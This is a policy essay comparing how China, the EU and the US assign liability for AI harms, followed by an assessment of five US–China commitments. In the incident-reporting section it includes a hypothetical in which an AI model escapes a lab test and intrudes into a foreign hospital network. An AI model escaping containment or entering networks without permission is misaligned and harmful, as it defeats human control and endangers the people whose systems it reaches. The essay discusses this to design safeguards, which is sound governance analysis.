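| Question | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
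| Who answers first? | The company that runs the service | Mainly the company that puts the system on the market, with lesser duties for the organisation using it | Whoever the victim can show was at fault, or the maker of a defective product |
| Fault or strict liability? | Fault for chatbots, strict liability for defective products | Strict liability for injury, property damage and lost data from defective software; mostly national fault rules for the rest | Varies by state: usually fault, with strict liability for some product defects |
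| What can a person demand after an automated decision? | An explanation, and the right to refuse a purely automated decision | An explanation, human review and a chance to contest the decision | Reasons for refused credit; more in some states |
| Which harms do the rules stress? | Banned content and social instability, as well as harm to users | Threats to health, safety and fundamental rights | Consumer injury, and catastrophic risk in three states |
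| Who checks the state? | Mostly its own superiors and Party inspectors; courts in some cases | Independent courts and data authorities, with security exceptions | Independent courts, with broad immunities for officials |

The word "provider" means different things in the AI Act and in Chinese rules for chatbots. In the AI Act, it means roughly the company that develops a system and puts its name on it, while a bank that uses the system to judge loan applicants is a "deployer". The Chinese rules put most duties on the provider, meaning the company that offers the service, whether or not it trained the model.

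Many services involve both a company that trained the model and one that rents it. *生成式人工智能对网络信息内容治理的挑战及其应对*, a Renmin University report by Yang Dong, Li Mingxuan and colleagues (2026), describes a chain in which A trains a model on data that B has cleaned, C sells access to the model, D builds an app and E types the prompt. The report proposes matching each company's duties to what that company can control. A company that trained its own model would answer for the training data, but one that rents a model wouldn't.

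That is fair to the companies, but the victim has to work out who controlled what. She has less to work out under the European Union's product directive, because she can claim the full amount from the maker of either the finished product or a defective component. The maker is still liable for the full amount if a third party was also careless. In the earlier example of an assisted car that kills a road worker, a Chinese court might make the driver pay 600,000 yuan and the carmaker 400,000. Under the directive, the family could claim the whole million from the carmaker, even if the driver had no money.

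**Fault or strict liability.** China and Europe both have strict liability for defective products, but they differ over whether a chatbot is a product. Li Shigong (2026) reports in *Can you sue AI for lying?* that the Hangzhou court treated the chatbot's output as a service. Under the European directive, software is a product but "information" isn't. If a medical chatbot tells a patient to double her dose, the directive doesn't settle whether that counts as defective software, as her lawyer would argue, or as bad information.

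A federal judge in Florida drew a similar line in May 2025, in a case discussed in *我们还是理性人吗？*, a Fudan University report by Xin Yanyan and colleagues (2026). Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, after her 14-year-old son took his own life. The judge let her product-liability claims go ahead, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned ideas or expression in the conversations.

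The systems also treat technical limits differently. The Hangzhou judges excused the company partly because nobody can yet make a chatbot answer correctly every time. In most EU countries, a maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. That defence wouldn't cover hallucinations, which the industry already knows about.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans companies from making decisions with serious effects on a person purely by software, unless a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person has explicitly agreed. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law allows companies to automate such decisions by default, but the person may then ask for an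 explanation and refuse the decision.

European courts have also closed some legal gaps that remain open in China. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so the scoring company is still accountable when a clerk at the lender approves the result without real review. In 2025 the court held that a company whose credit assessment had led to a customer being refused a €10-a-month phone contract had to explain the procedure it had actually used, and that handing over a formula wasn't enough. China has no comparable ruling on Article 24 that lower courts must follow.

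On prices, though, the Chinese text is stronger. Article 24 forbids unreasonably different terms for different people, although the shopper has to prove that the price was unreasonable. EU consumer law generally requires only that online sellers tell customers when software has personalised the price, and New York has a similar disclosure rule.

American federal law requires a lender to give the main reasons for refusing credit, but not to have a person review the decision. Colorado's SB 26-189 would add notices, explanations and human review from January 2027, though Mills reports that a federal court has put enforcement on hold. Rules from California's privacy agency will let people opt out of some important automated decisions, also from January 2027.

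China's lists of banned content usually begin with threats to the state, and nothing in the EU's AI Act resembles the Chinese ban on "historical nihilism". But the EU also regulates harm to society through its Digital Services Act, which makes the largest platforms assess risks to elections and public debate. China and the EU differ more in how they treat the removal of lawful posts. In the EU, the platform must give its reasons and let the author appeal, and the author can still go to an independent court. Chinese companies face little risk of being penalized for removing too much.

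The usual contrast between China and the West holds up best on who checks the state, though Western governments exempt themselves from many rules. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover national security, and public authorities have until 2030 to make their older high-risk systems comply. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult a risk score whose formula was a trade secret, as long as the score didn't decide the sentence.

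Still, citizens and campaign groups have successfully sued governments over automated decisions. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped a system that searched combined government data for possible welfare fraud, because the law behind it violated the right to private life. Michigan agreed to pay US$20 million after its software wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud. Neither government could stop the lawsuit against it. In the Henan case, by contrast, there was no public judgment on what the depositors were owed.

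### One false accusation in Chengdu, Munich and Atlanta

Chen, the interpreter a chatbot confused with a fraudster, could have lived in any of these cities. Suppose a client reads the chatbot's answer and cancels a US$2,000 job. Chen complains the next day, and the company does nothing for three weeks.

She should win in Chengdu under the Supreme People's Court's notice rule. Six months before the court adopted that rule, Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, argued in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* (2026) that a claim like hers shouldn't depend on a complaint. Like Xu Minchuan, Cheng treats a chatbot's answer as the provider's own act, because the provider controls the data, the algorithm and the model.

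Cheng adds the condition that someone other than the victim must have seen the answer, because otherwise the victim's reputation hasn't suffered. Chen meets this condition. Read strictly, it could have caused trouble for Li, the Nanjing lawyer, who found the false conviction by searching for his own name.

In Munich, Chen could ask for a correction without showing that anyone else had seen the answer. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets her demand that they correct or erase it. If she sued for damages, she would have to prove that the company broke the rules and that she suffered harm, but the company would then have to prove that it wasn't responsible. She would therefore have a better chance of recovering the US$2,000 than in Chengdu, even though the client cancelled before she complained.

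German defamation law is closer to China's. Cheng cites a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that Google could be responsible for defamatory search suggestions, but normally only if it failed to act once it knew about them. Courts may be stricter with chatbots. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued a preliminary order against xAI because its chatbot, Grok, had posted a false claim about a campaign group's funding.

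The new product directive wouldn't help Chen, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not harm to reputation. If the accusation caused a medically certified depression, she might bring a claim under the directive, but she would then have to argue that the answer was more than "information".

The most relevant precedent in Atlanta is discouraging for plaintiffs. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated an answer for a journalist stating that Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. He lost in May 2025. Cheng attributes the ruling to a federal court, but a Georgia state court issued it after the case was sent back there. The judge found that OpenAI hadn't been careless and that a reasonable reader, given the warnings, wouldn't have taken the answer as fact. The Hangzhou judges reasoned in much the same way. Walters had also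 suffered no loss because, unlike Chen's client, the journalist didn't believe the AI's answer.

Chen faces a further obstacle that doesn't exist in the other two systems. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites from liability for what other people post, and American scholars disagree about whether it covers chatbots. Some say it does, because a model only rearranges third-party material. Eugene Volokh replies that someone who copies each word of a libel from somewhere else has still written the libel, and that immunity would leave the victim with nobody to sue. Peter Henderson and colleagues say the answer depends on how the system works, and that text copied directly from a website is probably protected while newly written text probably isn't.

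If a court applied Section 230, Chen would lose even after three weeks of silence, because the immunity doesn't end when the company learns that a statement is false. Without the immunity, her complaint would help her a lot, and an American jury could award far more than a Chinese or German judge. She would also have the best chance of seeing the company's internal tests, since American procedure lets plaintiffs demand such records before trial. She almost certainly wouldn't get a court-ordered apology like Li's.

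Defamation and privacy rules, most of them older than chatbots, govern nearly all of this, and the AI Act and the frontier laws play almost no part.

### How Chinese scholars describe the West

The Renmin report places China on a "middle road" (中间道路) between a lightly regulated United States and a strictly regulated EU. Yang and colleagues say American policy relies on existing law, company promises and the broad immunity of Section 230. They credit the EU with global influence but warn that heavy, uniform duties can hold back AI development. In their account, China wrote specific rules early without committing to a general law.

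The sequence is accurate, but whether China is in the "middle" depends on the measure, and the label flatters China by making all its rules look moderate. China is stricter than the EU on content, and it requires ordinary public chatbots to go through a filing process that has no close EU equivalent. It is more lenient than the EU on compensation for defective software. The report also came out in April 2026, before the EU postponed its high-risk duties, and contains little about the American states.

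Yang and colleagues propose in their report that courts be allowed to presume a company was at fault if it refuses to hand over necessary information, such as the record of a conversation. The EU's withdrawn AI Liability Directive contained a similar idea.

The Fudan report gives more space to actual American disputes. Besides Garcia's case, it examines the lawsuit that Matthew and Maria Raine brought against OpenAI after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90 percent confidence, and that nobody intervened. OpenAI responds that Adam bypassed its safeguards, violating its terms of use, and that his suicidal thoughts went back years.

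The January 2026 settlement with Garcia ended the case before any court had decided whether the company was liable, and a settlement doesn't bind other courts. Xin and colleagues go too far when they treat the settlement as a precedent for making a platform bear real responsibility.

They are on firmer ground with the state laws on AI companions:

| | New York | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
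| Reminder during long use | At least every 3 hours that the companion is an AI | At least every 3 hours for known minors, with advice to take a break | Every 2 hours for everyone |
| User in crisis | Refer to crisis services | Refer to crisis services, and report yearly | Step in, and alert a guardian or emergency contact |
| Who can enforce the rules | The state's attorney general | Injured users, who can claim at least US$1,000 per violation | The internet regulator |

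Xin and colleagues conclude that American law still assumes a "rational person" who will choose sensibly once told that she is talking to a machine. A lonely user may know this and still be unable to leave. This is a good criticism, but it isn't specifically Chinese. Much of their evidence comes from American complaints, psychologists and journalists, and Garcia and the Raines make a similar argument about their sons. California also gives users the power to enforce its rules themselves, which the Chinese companion rules do not.

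### Culture or politics?

In 2020 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, among them Zeng Yi, argued that mistrust between China and the West owes more to misunderstanding, and less to deep disagreement, than people suppose. The legal texts give this view a fair amount of support. Cheng notes that the Civil Code's notice rules drew on American law, and the Personal Information Protection Law resembles the GDPR in many places. Courts in Hangzhou and Georgia gave similar reasons for finding chatbot companies not liable. South Korea's Confucian tradition is at least as strong as China's, yet its AI law has a "high-impact" category much like the EU's "high-risk" one.

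Pascale Fung and Hubert Etienne argue the opposite in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, which compares the principles of China's expert committee with those of the EU's expert group. They argue that principles that look alike can have different meanings and serve different goals.

Some terms have different meanings in Chinese and Western documents. 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese document on AI 安全 can cover both a faulty brake and a political protest. Transparency in the GDPR means informing the people whose data a company uses, while in the Chinese filing system it mainly means informing the regulator.

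The Chinese and Western systems differ mostly in who can enforce a rule and against whom. Governments chose that, so the differences don't need a cultural explanation. None of the provisions that would decide Chen's case contains the word "harmony". A Chinese official and a German one could agree on every sentence about human oversight of a hiring program, but they would disagree if they applied the same sentences to the police. No Chinese court has the power to strike down a law, whereas in 2023 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down rules that let the police in Hesse and Hamburg search combined databases by computer for possible suspects, because the rules set too few limits.

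## Which shared commitments could support international agreements

China and Western governments have already accepted many of the same sentences about AI. For a sentence to support an international agreement, both sides have to mean roughly the same thing by it, and each needs some way to find out whether the other is keeping to it. Five commitments are worth testing against that standard:

- humans and organisations stay responsible, never the machine
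- humans control nuclear weapons and other lethal decisions
- AI-generated content carries a label
- governments report serious AI incidents to each other
- developers test models for dangerous capabilities before release

### What they have accepted together

| Text | China | United States | European Union countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics, November 2021 | Yes | No, it wasn't a member at the time | Yes |
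| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Several, and the EU itself |
| UN General Assembly resolution on safe AI, March 2024 | Yes | Yes, it led the drafting | Yes |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Yes | Yes | Not involved |
| Paris AI summit statement, February 2025 | Yes | No | Most |

None of these texts is a treaty, and the UNESCO recommendation shows how little endorsement can require of a government. It rules out using AI for "social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". China joined the consensus in the same year that MERICS described its mass surveillance and the profiling of Uyghurs. Several European governments that adopted the text also let their intelligence agencies collect communications in bulk.

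### Shanghai in July 2026

Xi Jinping gave a rare public speech on AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he wanted laws, monitoring and emergency systems to ensure that AI is "always under human control". In the same passage he objected to "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase Beijing often uses about American export controls.

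Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS noticed that Xi also spoke of "loss of control" (失控), his first known use of the phrase about AI. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments, Arcesati doubts we can yet tell whether he shares the worries of Western safety researchers. "Controllability" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

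The host's summary of the conference, published in full by Jiemian as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), deals more with accountability. It calls on leading companies to put guardrails on their models, and on operators of AI agents to set clear limits and keep records that let people trace what the agents did. But a host can issue a chair's statement without every delegation agreeing to each line.

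The conference also produced an International AI Ethical Governance Action Plan, which China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) lists among the key outcome documents. The plan is an ethical guideline, so it is not binding.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has a firmer legal basis. On 16 July, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing it in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). It is meant to promote cooperation and help poorer countries develop AI. Its published aims and principles don't include inspecting developers or penalising anyone. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees it as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies, and writes in the DigiChina collection that a broader range of countries would have to join for the effort to look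 convincing. For now, WAICO seems better placed to train officials than to enforce commitments.

### What the talks with Washington have produced

The current US–China talks grew out of a hacking scare. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown flaws in widely used software and that it would not release the model publicly. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society describes how Beijing's reaction changed in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Officials first suspected American hype, but then began to worry that US firms would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese networks stayed exposed, which gave China its own reason to talk.

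| Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The two leaders agree to hold an intergovernmental dialogue |
| Washington, September | They set up the dialogue and agree to create a channel for reporting incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | They favour "minimum guardrails" but don't define them |

The U.S. and Chinese governments published separate accounts of the September deal, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American text calls the subject of the dialogue "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed on the new name. Beijing evidently did not consider itself obliged to use it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)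 reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the working groups.

In Shenzhen, Trump told NBC that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition" of minimum guardrails for AI. He said the same day that he opposed strong regulation and wouldn't allow it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Both governments had promised to hold the next round of the dialogue by the end of November. A caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the round as due that month. No result seems to have become public by early December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

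### Humans answer, never the machine

Governments agreed in the UNESCO recommendation that responsibility must always lie with natural or legal persons, and that "AI systems should not be given legal personality themselves". Chinese courts already take this approach. The United States was not a party to the recommendation, but Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI.

The negative half of this commitment, that machines are not held liable, means the same everywhere. It is also easy to check, because a lawyer can read any country's statutes and leading judgments to see whether a machine has ever been held liable. However, Samm Sacks of New America, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, heard speakers at small forums in Shanghai ask whether AI agents should have legal status, including liability.

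The systems differ on the positive half, naming which human or company answers, because their liability rules differ. An agreement could avoid that problem by requiring only that whoever ran the AI can be identified. Suppose a Shanghai company's AI agent books cargo space with a Rotterdam shipper and supplies forged safety papers. The shipper needs to learn which company ran the agent and to get the log of what the agent did, but it doesn't need China to adopt Dutch law. The traceability called for in the Chair's Statement would help with this, and a Western government could support it without giving anything up. Without a traceability clause, this commitment would mostly confirm what courts already do.

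### Nuclear weapons, and everything else that kills

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, point out that neither side gave anything up to make this commitment. Each had its own reasons to keep a human in control, and the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce the commitment.

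The Lima sentence is narrow because it covers the nuclear decision but not the information behind it. Two months earlier, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, about 60 countries including the United States had endorsed a blueprint that called for human control over everything critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision. China attended but didn't endorse it. Suppose warning software shows a president, with 97 percent confidence, that 40 missiles are on their way and that eight minutes remain. If the president orders a launch based on that warning, the Lima commitment is still met because a human made the decision.

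Nobody can verify even the narrow commitment to keep a human in charge of nuclear launch decisions. No nuclear power will let a rival inspect its command software, and satellite images can't show whether a person or software makes the decision. The commitment rests on self-interest, which is fairly strong here because a leader who hands the launch decision to software also loses control over their own survival.

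A wider promise would be harder to make. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Reuters report, carried in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), rests on Bessent's account alone. A single drone strike might not count as "major", and someone who approved an operation a week earlier could count as "involved".

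China's own papers on military AI leave even more room. Its 2021 position paper calls for keeping weapons under human control, which sounds strict. But in papers for UN talks on autonomous weapons, in 2018 and again in 2022, China described the kind it considers unacceptable by five features:

1. It is lethal.
2. No human intervenes at any point while it carries out its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
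4. It kills regardless of conditions and targets.
5. It learns on its own and grows beyond what humans expected.

A weapon apparently has to meet all five criteria to count as unacceptable. A drone that selects and kills people by itself but turns back on a recall signal fails the third, so it isn't unacceptable, even if the enemy jams the signal in every real battle. Hardly any army would want a weapon that meets all five, because it would be as dangerous to its owner as to anyone else. China can therefore support a ban on such weapons and still build nearly all the weapons its engineers have in mind.

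The United States keeps its options open differently, through a Pentagon directive that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and leaves commanders and officials to decide what is appropriate. The UNESCO text is clearer than either position. It says that "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems", but only "as a rule", which allows exceptions.

The obvious next step on nuclear weapons would be to include Russia. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a joint declaration that nuclear war must never be fought. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, summarizes the text in four points, none of which is about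 AI. Adding the Lima sentence would have required little concession from the three leaders.

### Labels on AI-generated content

Labelling AI-generated content gets less attention at summits, but it is a stronger basis for agreement. In the UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024, governments encouraged watermarks and labels that help people tell where content came from. China already requires such labels, and the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form. The United States has no federal rule, but a California law requires large providers to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems create.

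Labelling is the easiest of these commitments to check, because anyone can test compliance without a government's permission. A researcher in Berlin could generate 100 pictures with each of ten Chinese services and count how many carry the hidden label, and someone in Beijing could do the same with American services. If a service labels only 40 of its 100 pictures, the researcher has the other 60 as evidence.

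Chinese and European labelling rules have somewhat different purposes. The provider's code in the Chinese hidden label, together with any user logs, helps police find a fraudster, or the author of a satirical video about a Party official. European law requires only a mark showing that a machine made the content, and its disclosure rules are less strict for obvious satire. A joint standard could cover this mark and leave out identifying information.

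Differences in format are a smaller obstacle. China's mandatory standard puts the label in its own field of the file, while many American companies use C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. Platforms would need software that reads both, or governments could recognise each other's formats, in line with the Chair's Statement, which calls for mutual recognition of standards. The basic weakness of hidden labels is that a screenshot removes them, whatever the format. Propagandists will take screenshots, so labelling works best for content from people who make little effort to deceive.

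### Telling each other when something goes wrong

The incident channel is the talks' most concrete result, but it is still largely undefined. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements didn't identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

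*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, sensibly lists what China and the United States still need to agree on. It says they should first define a "major risk", because nothing else can work without that definition. They should then settle which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens to a side that doesn't report. The account argues that without reports, nobody builds up the record of cases needed to learn how these failures develop.

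Countries may define "incident" differently. China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents grade an attack partly by how widely it spreads illegal information. A Chinese official might therefore treat a hijacked chatbot that sends a banned political video to a million people as serious, while an American official would see a free-speech issue and a bug. Reporting deadlines also differ. Operators of critical systems in China have about an hour to report a serious cyber incident. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a company has two days to report that its model badly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

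A narrow definition would avoid most of this. The two governments could start with a single kind of event, an AI system entering a computer network in the other country without permission. Suppose an American company's model breaks out of a test and gets into a hospital network in Wuhan. The company tells Washington, which alerts Beijing through the channel. The hospital can then disconnect its machines that night. Without the warning, it might spend weeks looking for a human hacker or, worse, decide that the intrusion was an American attack.

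But a government that sends an alert also reveals to a rival that the lab's containment is poor, and perhaps how the model got in. If it stays silent, it may not be caught. The hospital's engineers might eventually trace the intrusion, so some checking is possible, but it comes late and only covers incidents that leave traces on the other side, so an escape that ended inside the lab would stay secret.

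Crisis communication also depends on both sides answering the call. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between defence ministers and Beijing refused. The September summit's promise to speed up work on military crisis communications suggests that both sides know of this weakness.

Yuyuan Tantian also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thinks his state could go first while Washington moves slowly. California can't sign a treaty with China, but it could publish what companies report to it under state law, and Chinese regulators could read that.

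### Testing before release

The Bletchley Declaration, which China signed, gives companies that build the most capable models a "particularly strong responsibility" for their safety, including through testing. China was absent on the second day of the Bletchley summit, when a smaller group of governments and companies agreed on testing models before release. The following May, the Chinese developer Zhipu joined OpenAI, Google and others in voluntarily committing to assess their most advanced models for severe risks.

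The US and Chinese governments seem willing to talk about testing AI models. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying on 10 November 2026 that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Abiri argues in Caixin that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. Schaefer expects China to tighten its own pre-release testing in any case.

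There is less agreement on what the tests should look for. The official standard for testing Chinese chatbots lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates core socialist values, but none deals specifically with biological weapons or hacking. An American lab that tests for dangerous capabilities would begin with those two. Chinese thinking is changing, though, and the 2025 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework covers loss of control and help with weapons. In the DigiChina collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers the plausible explanation that the dangers of Chinese models seemed distant when the models lagged, but Beijing has to take them more seriously now that the models are close to the frontier.

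Verification is easier for American testers than for Chinese ones. MacCarthy and Schonander note that Chinese models are almost all open source, so American testers can download them and test them freely. An American government institute did this with DeepSeek's models in 2025. Chinese testers can't do the same with closed American models, and Anthropic refused when a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos. Outsiders can test even the open models only once they are released, which is too late to learn whether the developer tested them first.

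The two sides could swap test methods without swapping models, which is roughly what Bessent described. This is fairly safe for hacking tests. But a good test question about biological weapons can hint at what to try, so the most useful tests are the ones each side will least want to share.

### How much to ask for

MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep the talks narrow. Technical officials from both countries would meet regularly to compare how they find and reduce a short list of risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and failures such as defective code that could wreck critical infrastructure. The officials would not bargain or discuss export controls, open-source policy or access to American models. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel," a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, meaning that each country adopts a safeguard because it finds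 it useful, whatever the other does.

The best evidence offered for better-matched delegations is the unsuccessful meeting between the US and Chinese governments in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, China sent mostly political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade complaints. Matching the delegations more closely would be easy to try.

Others want agreements to go further. Chris McGuire, who worked for the Biden administration, favours agreements that would constrain China's AI development somewhat and American capabilities modestly. The analyst Paul Triolo wants red lines around AI-enabled cyberattacks, biosecurity and autonomous military escalation. More than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state have asked the UN for binding limits on AI.

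The argument for binding limits is about competition. Suppose careful testing delays a model by three months. A company that waits may lose customers to a foreign rival that doesn't. Each government might accept the delay if the other did too, but neither wants to be the only one. A binding rule would address this if each side could verify that the other was obeying it. Sharing better tests would not be enough, because a lab with excellent tests still has a reason to rush them.

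MacCarthy and Schonander can answer that countries have a selfish reason to test models, because a dangerous model threatens the country that developed it first. That argument is persuasive for a model that might crash the local power grid, but weaker for one that mainly helps criminals abroad, because the developer's country gets the revenue while other countries suffer the damage.

Events this autumn have given sceptics more reason for doubt. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the two leaders held hands and hugged but reached no settlement on chips. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect those curbs and American politics to test the truce. In the interview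 where he praised the military understanding, Bessent also said American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

Some sceptics add that "safety" in a Chinese document can include censorship, so a Western government that signs up to "safe AI" may see its endorsement used to justify blocking dissidents. Broad declarations do carry this risk, but an agreement can mostly avoid it by describing an event, such as a model entering a hospital's network, and never using the word "safe".

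Their objection about verification is the hardest to answer. During the Cold War, each side could count the other's missile silos from space. An AI model is a file, and a data centre training a forbidden model looks like one training a translation app. Binding limits on capabilities would need inspectors inside the companies, and with Trump promising to block strong rules and Beijing resentful about chips, neither government will let them in soon. The modest approach is right for test methods but too weak for incidents, because a channel that no one is required to use will go unused in an emergency.

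### The five in order of readiness

| Rank | Commitment | What is ready | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans answer, never the machine | Laws and courts already agree, and anyone can read them | A duty to make the responsible company traceable |
| 2 | Labels | Laws in China, the EU and California, and a cheap test | A federal American rule and a shared format |
| 3 | Human control of lethal decisions | The nuclear sentence, from both leaders | Any means of checking it, and a usable definition for other weapons |
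| 4 | Incident reports | An agreed channel | Thresholds, deadlines, staff and a duty to report |
| 5 | Tests before release | Willingness to compare methods | A shared list of dangers and access to closed models |

The order of the middle three is debatable. Nuclear control would rank first if a leader's promise were enough, and near the bottom if the commitment had to cover drones. It ranks above incident reporting because the sentence on nuclear control already exists and each side has strong reasons of its own to honour it, whereas the incident channel can't work until officials agree when to use it.

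How ready a commitment is for agreement is a poor guide to how much time negotiators should spend on it. The first commitment could go into a joint statement next week, but it would affect few companies. Incident reporting could be ready soon because most of what it lacks is drafting. The text would need to specify one kind of incident, a deadline in hours, and a named office in each capital that is staffed at night. The two governments could agree on these terms in Miami without settling what superintelligence is or who may buy which chips.
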